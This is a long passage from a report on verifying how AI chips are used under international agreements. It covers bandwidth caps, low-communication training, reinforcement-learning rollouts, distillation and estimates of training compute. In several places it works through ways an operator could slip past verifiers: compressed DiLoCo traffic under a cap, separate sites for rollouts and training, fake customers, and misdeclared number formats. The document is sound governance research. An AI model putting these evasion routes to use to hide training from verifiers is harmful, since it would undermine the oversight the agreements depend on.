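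It isn't clear whether larger scale would help the operator or the verifier. Thousands of chips working in step produce a much stronger rhythm than one, and all of them have to keep up the disguise. But the evidence on disguised training comes from single GPUs, eight-GPU machines and simulated sites, and the overhead figures come from models with at most 21 billion weights. It is reasonably well supported that defenders have the advantage over a cloud tenant who reuses a known disguise. If an owner can study the detector, the white-box results favour the owner until the verifier has seen the new disguise and refitted the detector.

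## Would limits on network bandwidth block training and permit inference?

Some researchers propose capping the traffic between groups of chips to make large training runs impractical. Large-scale training sends far more data between groups than inference does, so a cap should slow training much more. This approach would avoid the need to recognise training, which an operator may disguise.

### Fast links inside a group, a slow link outside it

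In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a bandwidth limit called "Fixed Set", in which manufacturers would build chips that communicate at full speed only with a small, fixed set of others. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing chips by putting the limit in the networking equipment. In their example, 128 chips have ordinary links of about 400 gigabits per second to one another, but the group can exchange only 1 megabit per second with anything outside it.

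A group that size can hold a whole copy of a large model and serve users by itself, so only prompts and answers have to cross the slow link. In a large training run, the gradient exchange between copies would have to cross it too. Inspectors can check the cables and switches with cameras and random visits, without seeing the weights, the data or the code. (A network tap that captures the content of the traffic would reveal much more.)

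Inspectors also have to make sure that no other link exists. Scher and Thiergart warn that 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a group to join a training run. They suggest enclosing each group in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

### Gradients compared with tokens

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. A group has to send its own gradients and receive the average, so about 2.7 terabytes cross its link in each training step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which the paper rounds to 10^11. For inference, the paper assumes a group of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at 2 bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per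 second, or roughly 10^6.

Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth, and moderate errors in the assumptions would not change the conclusion. A step lasting a minute would cut the training figure by a factor of six. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, but compression could more than make up for the shortfall. Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap for Llama 3.1 405B, which they estimated needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes per second for reading prompts.

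The estimate assumes that each group handles a request from start to finish. If an operator runs prefill in one group and decode in another, it has to send the cache of intermediate results between them. Llama's cache takes up half a megabyte per token, and Scher and Thiergart assume that 128 chips read prompts at 40,000 tokens per second. Sending the cache at that rate would produce about 20 gigabytes of traffic per second, only six or seven times less than training. An operator under a cap would have to keep both phases in the same group, perhaps with some loss of efficiency.

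### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype from two servers, each with two A100s, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its weights for each token. They also ran inference for text, images and video. Software on each server reported the network traffic every 15 seconds.

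Training traffic averaged about 1 gigabyte per second in one recording and 2 to 3 in the main results, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. This matches the estimated ratio of 100,000 or more, but the set-up exaggerated the difference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin divided the weights of the model being trained among all four chips, so the servers had to send each other weights as well as gradients in every step. An operator evading a cap would keep a full copy of the weights in each group.

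Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second, eight times as high as Scher and Thiergart's. All three kinds of inference stayed below it, but image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second when producing one image every two seconds, so doubling that rate would exceed the cap. They estimate that the DeepSeek-R1 service would also exceed it, at 1.4 megabytes per second. They say their thresholds are specific to the models and cluster they tested, so a real agreement would probably need a separate cap for each type of declared service.

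Loading a model also exceeds the cap. At 1 megabyte per second, the weights of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 15 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps one every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator could first load the weights onto a server the verifier trusts, which would check them and pass them on. The fast link should probably carry data only inwards, since training also requires each group to send data out. Reinforcement learning complicates this exception because it regularly sends new weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

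### Training that communicates less

The main objection to a cap is that copies of a model do not have to exchange gradients in every step. DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets each group train its own copy for *H* steps, often 100 or more. Each group then compares its weights with those it started from, and the groups average the differences:

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ*(start) − *θ*(*m*))

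Here *M* is the number of groups and *θ*(*m*) denotes the weights that group *m* has reached. The method treats Δ as a gradient, uses it to update the starting weights, and gives the updated weights to every group for the next round.

DiLoCo divides total traffic by *H*, but each exchange is still a large burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in fragments while training continues, which also lowers the peak. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that lets groups run at different speeds without waiting for each other. This version is mainly meant to keep training going when chips fail, so these methods are likely to improve even if nobody is trying to evade a cap.

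Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps. Traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off their alarm, set at 1 megabyte per second.

The DiLoCo run had no enforced cap, but the effect of one is easy to estimate. At a cap of 1 megabyte per second, sending the run's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run must have lasted roughly an hour and a half, since it sent 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second. If the DiLoCo run took about as long, the cap would have made it about 20 times slower.

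However, this was DiLoCo in its simplest form. If the operator spread the 100 gigabytes evenly over an hour and a half, the rate would be about 20 megabytes per second. Compressing the data 146-fold, as the developers of a model called Covenant-72B did, would reduce that to 0.14 megabytes per second. The run would then fit under the cap and produce less traffic than image generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test spreading and compression together.

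The same savings matter for large models. The table, based on Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, shows the average one-way traffic for a group of 128 chips.

| Activity or limit | Traffic per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, exchange every step | 131 GB |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 1.3 GB |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | 13 MB |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 146-fold | 1.8 MB |
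| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap | 1 MB |
| Scher and Thiergart's cap | 0.125 MB |
| Text inference, reading prompts | 0.085 MB |

Scher and Thiergart chose their cap to make training about 100 times slower in the 13-megabyte case. In the 1.8-megabyte case, it would make training only about 14 times slower, and the looser cap would less than double the training time. These figures come from multiplying the savings together, though, and nobody has shown that a model this large would learn well with both.

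### How far have low-communication runs got?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published DiLoCo-based run. Its developers trained a model with 72.7 billion weights over the internet, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, and the model matched Meta's older Llama 2 70B. The run still used only about a twentieth of the compute set as the EU's threshold and an eightieth of that used for Llama 3.1 405B.

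Other evidence comes from smaller models. Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion weights, using eight groups and about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The developers of INTELLECT-1, another model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator could lengthen that interval to obscure the pattern. This might defeat an alarm triggered by regular bursts, but a hard cap would still limit the total traffic.

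Waiting longer between exchanges can make the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports experiments in which eight copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights were connected by links of 100 megabits per second. When the copies synchronised every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36 per cent of the time. Synchronising every 1,000 steps raised this to 85 per cent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. At 1 megabyte per second, each exchange would take 12.5 times as long, so the chips would be busy only about 4 per cent of the time when synchronising every 100 steps and about 31 per cent when synchronising every 1,000.

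Rahman simulated the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP with groups no more powerful than 16 H100s, assuming the operator has up to two years and buys the cheapest suitable hardware.

| Bandwidth per group | Groups needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

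The last row, at 1.25 megabytes per second, is close to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap. The steep rise in cost is probably the best evidence that a cap at that level would still hinder low-communication training. It is weaker evidence about an operator that already owns the chips, because the last row requires about 49,000 of them and Meta's 150-megawatt site has 83,000. Larger groups would also help the operator because each could hold a bigger model and do more work between exchanges. Rahman warns that the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies.

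Rahman rejects bandwidth caps as a way to stop hidden training over the internet, because ordinary broadband is fast enough and governments could not realistically slow everyone's connection. These objections do not apply to a cap inside a data centre that inspectors can visit.

Low-communication training could also weaken the power signal at a site's meter. If eight equal groups train without waiting for each other, their power swings partly cancel, and the total swing is about 2.8 times that of one group instead of eight times. Each group would still have its own rhythm, so a meter closer to the chips might detect it.

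### Could the cap be tighter?

A verifier could limit incoming and outgoing traffic separately. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a 128-chip group writing answers with Llama sends out only 17 kilobytes per second. Capping outgoing traffic just above that rate would slow even the 1.8-megabyte case by a factor of about 100. Such a cap works for text, but a group that generates images would need a much higher limit.

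Smaller groups would also help block training. A group of 128 H100s has 10.2 terabytes of memory, enough for Llama's full training state of 7.29 terabytes. A group of 16 has 1.28 terabytes, enough to serve the model but not to train it in the usual way. To train it, the operator would have to split each copy of the model across several groups, which would then need to exchange intermediate results for every token.

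Those results are much larger than the tokens. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even a model designed to keep the results small could train on only 12.5 tokens per second under their cap, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta trained Llama on about 2.6 million tokens per second. But small groups serve large models less efficiently. An operator might also get around the memory limit by moving some of the training state to the host computers, though this would slow training.

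### What else could go wrong?

Loading models and low-communication training are two of nine drawbacks that Sarbakysh and Moskvin list. The most immediate is that their prototype is "trivially spoofable", because it runs on the operator's own machines. It needs perhaps only a few weeks of engineering and could suit a company that wants to show good faith. A verifier facing a hostile operator would need separate equipment to enforce the limit.

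According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits bandwidth at each server tray. The prototype uses data processing units, which Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes as programmable network processors that handle traffic separately from the server's main processor.

The other listed drawbacks are practical. The limiter has to fit each site's network layout, and the operator might find a hidden channel around it. The limiter also cannot distinguish one model's inference from another's. Finally, an operator could accept slower training and run for longer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider this a minor problem because a reasonable cap would slow training by a factor of about 100, but the figures for compressed DiLoCo suggest that their cap may not slow it that much.

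A cap does not stop training inside one group. At the speeds assumed earlier for an H100, 128 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold, but newer chips would take less time, and many useful models require far less compute.

The last drawback is that a cap mainly restricts training that updates all of a model's weights. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so groups exchange gradients only for those. If the added weights were a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an exchange every 500 steps would average about 0.26 megabytes per second, well below Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap even without compression. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also expect reinforcement learning to be harder to block, because most of its computation is inference. They leave both LoRA and reinforcement learning to future work.

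## Do reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation blur the line?

When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on existing text, every chip ran forward passes, backward passes and weight updates. Developers now also train models on model-written text, and generating that text is ordinary inference. The weights change later, often on other chips and sometimes at another company. A chip does much the same calculation whether a company uses inference to serve customers or as part of training in the lab, but Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the growth of inference will affect governance very differently in the two cases.

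### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. NVIDIA (2026) describes the cycle in a post about Dynamo, its software for running inference on many machines. Worker chips run the model to produce attempts, called rollouts. A rollout may be one answer to a maths problem, or a long session in which the model explores a code repository, edits files and runs tests. Software scores each rollout, for example by checking the answer. Training chips use the scores to update the weights so that successful attempts become more likely, then send the new weights to the worker chips for the next round.

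Only the training chips do a backward pass, and their share of the run depends on whether one counts FLOP or chip-time. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6, so a developer that trains once on every token it generates uses a quarter of its FLOP for rollouts. The rollouts' share is higher if the developer discards some of them, as developers often do with problems that the model always or never solves. Generating also uses chips much less efficiently than training does, so rollouts take up a larger share of chip-time than of FLOP. In the table, a chip is assumed to reach 10 per cent of its peak speed when generating and 40 per cent when training.

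| Rollouts kept for training | Rollouts' share of FLOP | Rollouts' share of chip-time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 57% |
| One in three | 50% | 80% |
| One in ten | 77% | 93% |

Published runs from 2025 are in the middle of this range. The Allen Institute for AI used 20 machines for rollouts and 8 for training to produce the 32-billion-weight version of its Olmo 3 reasoning model, so about 71 per cent of the chips were doing inference. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model of the same size, on rollouts from machines around the world. Generating the rollouts took roughly four times as much compute as training.

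Reinforcement learning usually follows a much longer period of training on text, called pre-training, and its share of total compute varies widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had used to train V3. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it reported that all training after pre-training used more than 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training. If rollouts took 80 per cent of the reinforcement learning compute in such a run, about 40 per cent of the run's total compute would look like inference. Current shares at the largest companies are hard to know from outside. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies with reasoning models,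 only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute.

### What a detector would miss

Suppose an operator runs reinforcement learning on 10,000 H100s for 90 days and keeps one rollout in three. It assigns 8,000 chips to rollouts and 2,000 to training so that both groups stay busy. The last row of the table applies the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari's counter-based classifier to one 30-second window.

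| | Rollout pool | Training pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Visible work | Prefill and decode | Forward and backward passes, gradient exchange, optimizer update |
| Computation in 90 days | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips flagged as training | 245 | 1,978 |

The classifier would find nearly all of the training pool. Its 245 flags in the rollout pool would not help to identify rollouts, because it would raise about as many if those chips were serving customers. A verifier that counted only the training pool would miss half of the FLOP and 80 per cent of the chip-time. It would estimate the run at 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the total is about 1.24 × 10^25.

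Better sensors would not fix this, since the rollout pool really is doing inference. A signature check might not help either. Kimpson tested his signature check on hidden training, not hidden rollouts. Rollouts would presumably match the reference if the operator has declared that it serves the same model to customers.

Training would also be harder to detect with a site power meter than in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, where the job accounted for 90 per cent of peak AI power. Here the training pool has a fifth of the chips, and its regular power pattern may be interrupted whenever it waits for rollouts. The operator could also put the training and rollout pools at different sites, as INTELLECT-2 shows. A verifier with access only to the rollout site would find no training there.

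### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Generation and training need even less contact than in reinforcement learning, because the operator can generate all the text first and train on it months later.

Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens to train a model with 8 billion weights. Generating them takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training the small model on them takes 4.8 × 10^22, so 94 per cent of the computation is inference. A single group of 128 H100s, of the kind that traffic caps allow, could do the training in about 11 days. The text would take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one disk.

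A company can also train on conversations with its customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative compute disclosure in which a company uses 19 per cent of its compute to serve customers and trains on 2 per cent of that. This is a difficulty for any hardware-based method, because someone may decide to train on a conversation long after the chips have finished producing it, and no measurement taken at the time could show whether that would happen.

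### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", usually a larger or more specialised one. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them, which is synthetic data generation under another name. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a version closer to reinforcement learning, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher marks them token by token. The penalty for each token is

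log *p*(student) − log *p*(teacher)

where *p* is the probability that each model gave to the token. If the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the penalty is 2.3. Training reduces the average penalty, which moves the student towards answers the teacher would have found likely.

In this version, the student's chips first run decode and then training. The teacher only needs to process the student's text in one pass, as in prefill, and return a number for each token. Some classifiers mistake prefill for training, so a verifier might get a false alarm from the teacher, whose weights never change.

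Distillation can also take much less computation than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that on-policy distillation gave a small model slightly better results on a mathematics test than reinforcement learning did, with 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920. A rule based on the student's computation would therefore count only about a tenth as much for the distilled model.

The teacher model may belong to a company that has not agreed to the distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train their own models. If so, the chips running Claude were serving what looked like ordinary customers, and Anthropic had to detect the distillation from the accounts' behaviour.

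### What could still separate rollouts from customers?

Reinforcement learning rollouts and serving customers both involve inference, but they differ in what happens around it, which gives a verifier several things to look for. No published experiment appears to have tested a detector based on any of these differences. Most of what is known about them comes from engineers trying to make reinforcement learning faster.

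**Weight refreshes** are probably the most distinctive sign. A company might replace its customer-facing model every few weeks, whereas rollout workers need new weights throughout a run. A full set of weights for a large model would take days to arrive under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, but the operator can send less. NVIDIA's software sends compressed differences between the old and new weights. With LoRA, the refresh can be smaller still, because only the added weights need to be sent. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a system in which the trainer and the rollout servers run on separate machines and exchange these added weights through ordinary cloud storage. The smallest set is a few megabytes, which would take seconds to send under the same cap.

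Refreshes can also be infrequent. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that in asynchronous reinforcement learning, the workers keep generating while the trainer updates the weights, so the trainer always learns from rollouts made with older weights. The trainer corrects for this by scaling each token's contribution by the probability the current model assigns to it divided by the probability the older model assigned. Their method worked with rollouts 2 and 8 updates old on mathematics and 64 updates old on tool-use tasks. An operator might therefore be able to refresh its workers only once every several dozen updates.

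**The destination of the outputs** differs too, since answers to customers leave the site and rollouts go to the scoring software and the trainer. A network tap could show this if both pools were on one site. But the operator could send the rollouts to a "customer" that it secretly controls and train on them elsewhere, because text needs very little bandwidth. If the model in the worked example were Llama 3.1 405B, the 8,000 rollout chips would generate about 7.7 trillion tokens in 90 days. At 2 bytes per token, that averages 2 megabytes per second for the whole pool, which a good home broadband connection could easily carry.

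**Scoring** leaves traces in the prompts. NVIDIA notes that many attempts often start from identical instructions or code, because the trainer compares several attempts at one task. Few customers send the same long prompt many times at once, so this repetition suggests training. To detect it, a verifier would have to see the prompts, or at least hashes of them, and allow for the standard instructions that companies put before every customer's request. Tests running alongside the model are weaker evidence of training, since customers' coding agents also run tests.

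**Timing** would be most revealing in synchronous reinforcement learning, where generation and training take turns. Chips that finish their rollouts early sit idle until the slowest one is done, and then the whole pool starts again, whereas customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day. However, asynchronous training would remove most of this pattern, and developers already have a strong reason to adopt it. Shen and colleagues report that it completed training steps 2.4 times as fast.

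A verifier might do better to disrupt the cycle than to try to detect it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping the memory of inference servers every few minutes, so that new weights are erased before they finish loading. It also proposes recomputing enough of the outputs that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data, which would stop an operator from smuggling out rollouts made with a secret model. It roughly estimates that either measure would probably defeat current training algorithms, and that working around them would take at least a year without rapid AI-driven research. No prototype has reached either threshold, and Amodo Design's early test of memory wiping took about a day for one rack.

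### How should rules count it?

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, lists the split of compute between training and inference among the properties that verifiers can check now or in the near future. That is plausible if "training" means only updating weights, but not if it also includes producing the training data.

One option is to count generation towards the training total, because a rule that leaves it out could miss most of a run's computation. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. In its three-day run, it played 4.9 million games and ran about 1,600 simulations to choose each move. At roughly 200 moves a game, that is about 1.6 trillion evaluations of positions, compared with 1.4 billion positions used for weight updates. Even if each position took three times as much computation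 in an update as in self-play, self-play made up more than 99 per cent of the total.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and names synthetic data generation as an example. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count it. Rollouts seem to fit the recital's description too. Erben and colleagues recommend including by default all computation that directly contributes to weight updates in deployed models, with specific exceptions. It is less clear whether the California and New York laws cover text that a company generates before the original training run.

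Attribution is harder because a company may use one set of synthetic data for five models, or buy it from someone who does not know how much computation generating it took. For distillation, the rule-maker also has to decide whether to count the teacher's training. If it is counted, the 8-billion-weight student above would inherit Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the EU threshold, as would thousands of other small models. If only the generation and the student's training are counted, the total is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. Neither total seems a good measure of how capable the student is.

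Another option is to permit inference only from listed models with frozen weights. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes this as establishing that the monitored chips run only inference from permitted models. The verifier would recompute a sample of outputs or ask for zero-knowledge proofs, and would also have to account for undeclared computation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes a list of models in its sample rules for an agreement between states, which would cover even models that a company uses only internally.

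Freezing the weights obstructs reinforcement learning because workers cannot load the updated model. If the operator trained a model on hidden chips, rollouts from the listed model would become steadily less relevant to it. Shen and colleagues' method tolerates a lag of 64 updates, but in a run of 20,000 updates, frozen workers would fall thousands of updates behind. The operator could still do what is essentially distillation, which the list does not prevent. The verifier could confirm that every output came from a permitted model while the operator collected the best outputs and trained on them elsewhere.

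The remaining option is to verify training itself, for example by checking that each run stays below an agreed number of FLOP. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. These processors could exchange signed messages and jointly confirm that training a model took less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. That could in principle connect the rollout pool to the training pool, but several technical problems remain. Ansari cites estimates that hardware of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have it.

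Cryptographic proofs are not yet practical for verifying frontier training either. According to a paper on zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training, earlier systems handled only inference or LoRA fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion weights. An acceptable system would have to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of a run, according to the same paper.

Some researchers would avoid the distinction by classifying work according to its purpose. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, with independent auditors checking the reports. Rollouts would then count as research because of their purpose. In Larsen and Dean's version, the company logs each workload's type, user, model, data and GPU-hours. They concede that the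 basic version could not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. In the worked example, auditors could look for the user behind each request to the 8,000 rollout chips, but they would be relying on the company's records and would still have to detect fake customers.

### Inference first?

Several groups favour building inference-only verification first. Lui says that *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, explicitly proposes this order, with verified training to follow. One claim Amodo wants to make provable is "This compute is only being used for inference and not training".

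The technical argument is that inference is easier to check than training. A verifier can recompute one answer from fixed weights and a short input, but checking a training step requires the weights, the optimizer state and the data at that point in a long run. In a discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one participant therefore suggests starting by verifying inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

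There is also a political argument for inference-only verification. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who does not claim to be an expert, points out that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inference-only verification would let the data centres turn back on. Governments might find a pause much easier to accept if their citizens and companies could keep using the AI they already had.

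On 1 December 2026, Lui cautioned against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She does not call it useless or ask researchers to switch entirely to training verification. She accepts that training verification is arguably more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue, whereas inference-only verification mainly supports a complete pause. If the field focused on inference-only verification and governments then decided to limit training rather than stop it, the tools they needed would not be ready.

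Synthetic data and distillation add to the reasons for caution because they can use a permitted model on monitored chips and then need only a small hidden site for training. The list of permitted models would also have to change eventually, since even a strict agreement would probably admit new models for medicine or security fixes. Deciding whether a new model had been trained within the rules would require verifying its training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* partly anticipates this need by requiring developers to commit to all their weight snapshots and intermediate training data. It also suggests that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough.

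Lifland raises a different problem, which applies even if no one trains in secret. AI systems now use inference to do a growing share of AI research. If an agreement stops training but leaves that research running, better algorithms will accumulate unused, and capabilities could jump when training resumes. A rival could also steal the algorithms in the meantime. To prevent this buildup, a verifier would have to know what the permitted inference was for, which neither power sensors nor recomputing outputs can show.

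## Can a verifier measure how much computation a run used?

The thresholds in European and American law depend on how large a training run was, which a classifier that recognises training does not measure. Engineers estimate the size in two ways. One uses the design of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, *D* is the number of training tokens, and 6 is the FLOP per weight per token for the forward and backward passes. The other estimate uses the hardware:

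*C* = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

### Both estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

For Llama's 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. For the second, Meta reports on the model's information page that training took 30.84 million H100-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a useful speed of 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second per chip, depending on the stage of training. At 400 trillion, which is about 40 per cent of the H100's peak, the total is

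30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion = 4.44 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 17 per cent more than the first estimate. Part of the gap comes from attention, which the first formula leaves out and which takes more computation as texts get longer. Meta used about 800 billion tokens to train the model on long texts. When Erben and colleagues allowed for attention and text length, their estimate rose to 4.06 × 10^25.

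Lost time may explain the rest of the difference. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, and a little over 90 per cent of the run's time went to useful training. If a tenth of the chip-hours went to failures and restarts, the hardware estimate falls to 4.00 × 10^25, within 2 per cent of the detailed estimate. This explanation is likely but not certain, because Meta does not specify whether its chip-hours include lost time or the fine-tuning that followed the main run.

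Recomputation can cause a similar gap in other runs. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, so their chips do more arithmetic than the first formula counts. Meta's engineers avoided recomputation for texts of 8,192 tokens, which made up most of the training.

A gap of 17 per cent is small for this field. Erben and colleagues compare both estimates for 23 models and find that the estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the two differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

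### Who supplies the inputs?

The developer supplies most of the inputs, and some have a large effect on the estimate. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights that uses only 13 billion for each token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion weights would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. A verifier that cannot inspect the model's design has to trust the developer about how many weights each token uses, which changes the estimate here by a factor of 31.

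The number of chips and the hours they ran are easier to check, because a cloud provider or an electricity bill can partly confirm them. But without knowing the utilisation, a verifier can only estimate the computation within a wide range. For Llama's chip-hours, utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent gives 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A cautious verifier that assumed full utilisation would get 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and conclude that the run might have crossed the American thresholds, although it used less than half that much.

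The estimate also depends on the number format. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit ones. A developer that trained in 8 bits but declared 16 could halve the verifier's hardware-based estimate. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which may overstate the total but should not understate it.

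They prefer the hardware estimate for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about the model. But it counts everything the chips did. Erben and colleagues would not count failed experiments, for example, but chip-hours alone cannot show whether a week was spent on a failed experiment or on part of the final run.

### A declared total and an undeclared run

Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a declared total from showing that no run is undeclared, and use different methods for each. A regulator could check a declared total by requiring both estimates, comparing them, and then calculating a third from the energy used. The AI Act already lets the European Commission demand the necessary documents. The comparison makes lying harder because a developer has to falsify several figures consistently, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect a developer who does so.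 To detect that, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware, or at least data from the cloud provider.

Their suggested tolerance looks too generous. They would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and they recommend combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number. Suppose Meta had given the right weights and tokens for Llama but declared only a tenth of its chip-hours. The estimates would be 3.79 × 10^25 and 0.44 × 10^25, a factor of 8.5 apart and so within the tolerance. The harmonic mean would be 0.8 × 10^25, below the EU's threshold. Honest estimates seldom differ by more than a factor of two, so a regulator could reasonably start asking questions at a factor of three.

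An undeclared run has no declared total to check. The regulator has to find everyone who could have trained a large model and make sure that none of them has released one in the EU without notifying the Commission. Cloud providers could identify customers who rent large amounts of computing, as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters from companies' announcements, chip sales and satellite images. Few companies have enough chips for such a run, so the list of candidates should be fairly short. But these methods don't show which candidates actually trained a model.

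Some evidence can help expose both false totals and secret runs. Employees can alert a regulator to either. A regulator can also test a released model and estimate the computation used from what models of that quality usually need. This requires no secrets from the developer, but the estimate is probably rough at best, because distillation can produce the same performance with far less computation and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed.

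### Why the same energy can pay for different amounts of work

Energy is the most attractive third estimate because a verifier can measure it with its own meter. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours, at the chips' rated power of 700 watts, come to 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or about 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. To convert a meter reading into a number of operations, the verifier has to know how much energy each operation took.

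In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues write a chip's power as

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is overhead, the power that the chip draws regardless of how much it computes. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each draws 200 watts above its overhead. So does a chip that performs 200 trillion at 1 picojoule. The power traces are identical, and the operator has several ways to move between them.

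| What the operator can change | Largest effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 times |
| Values of the data | 1.88 times |
| Voltage | About 1.5 times (assumed) |
| Where the data is in memory | 1.04 times |

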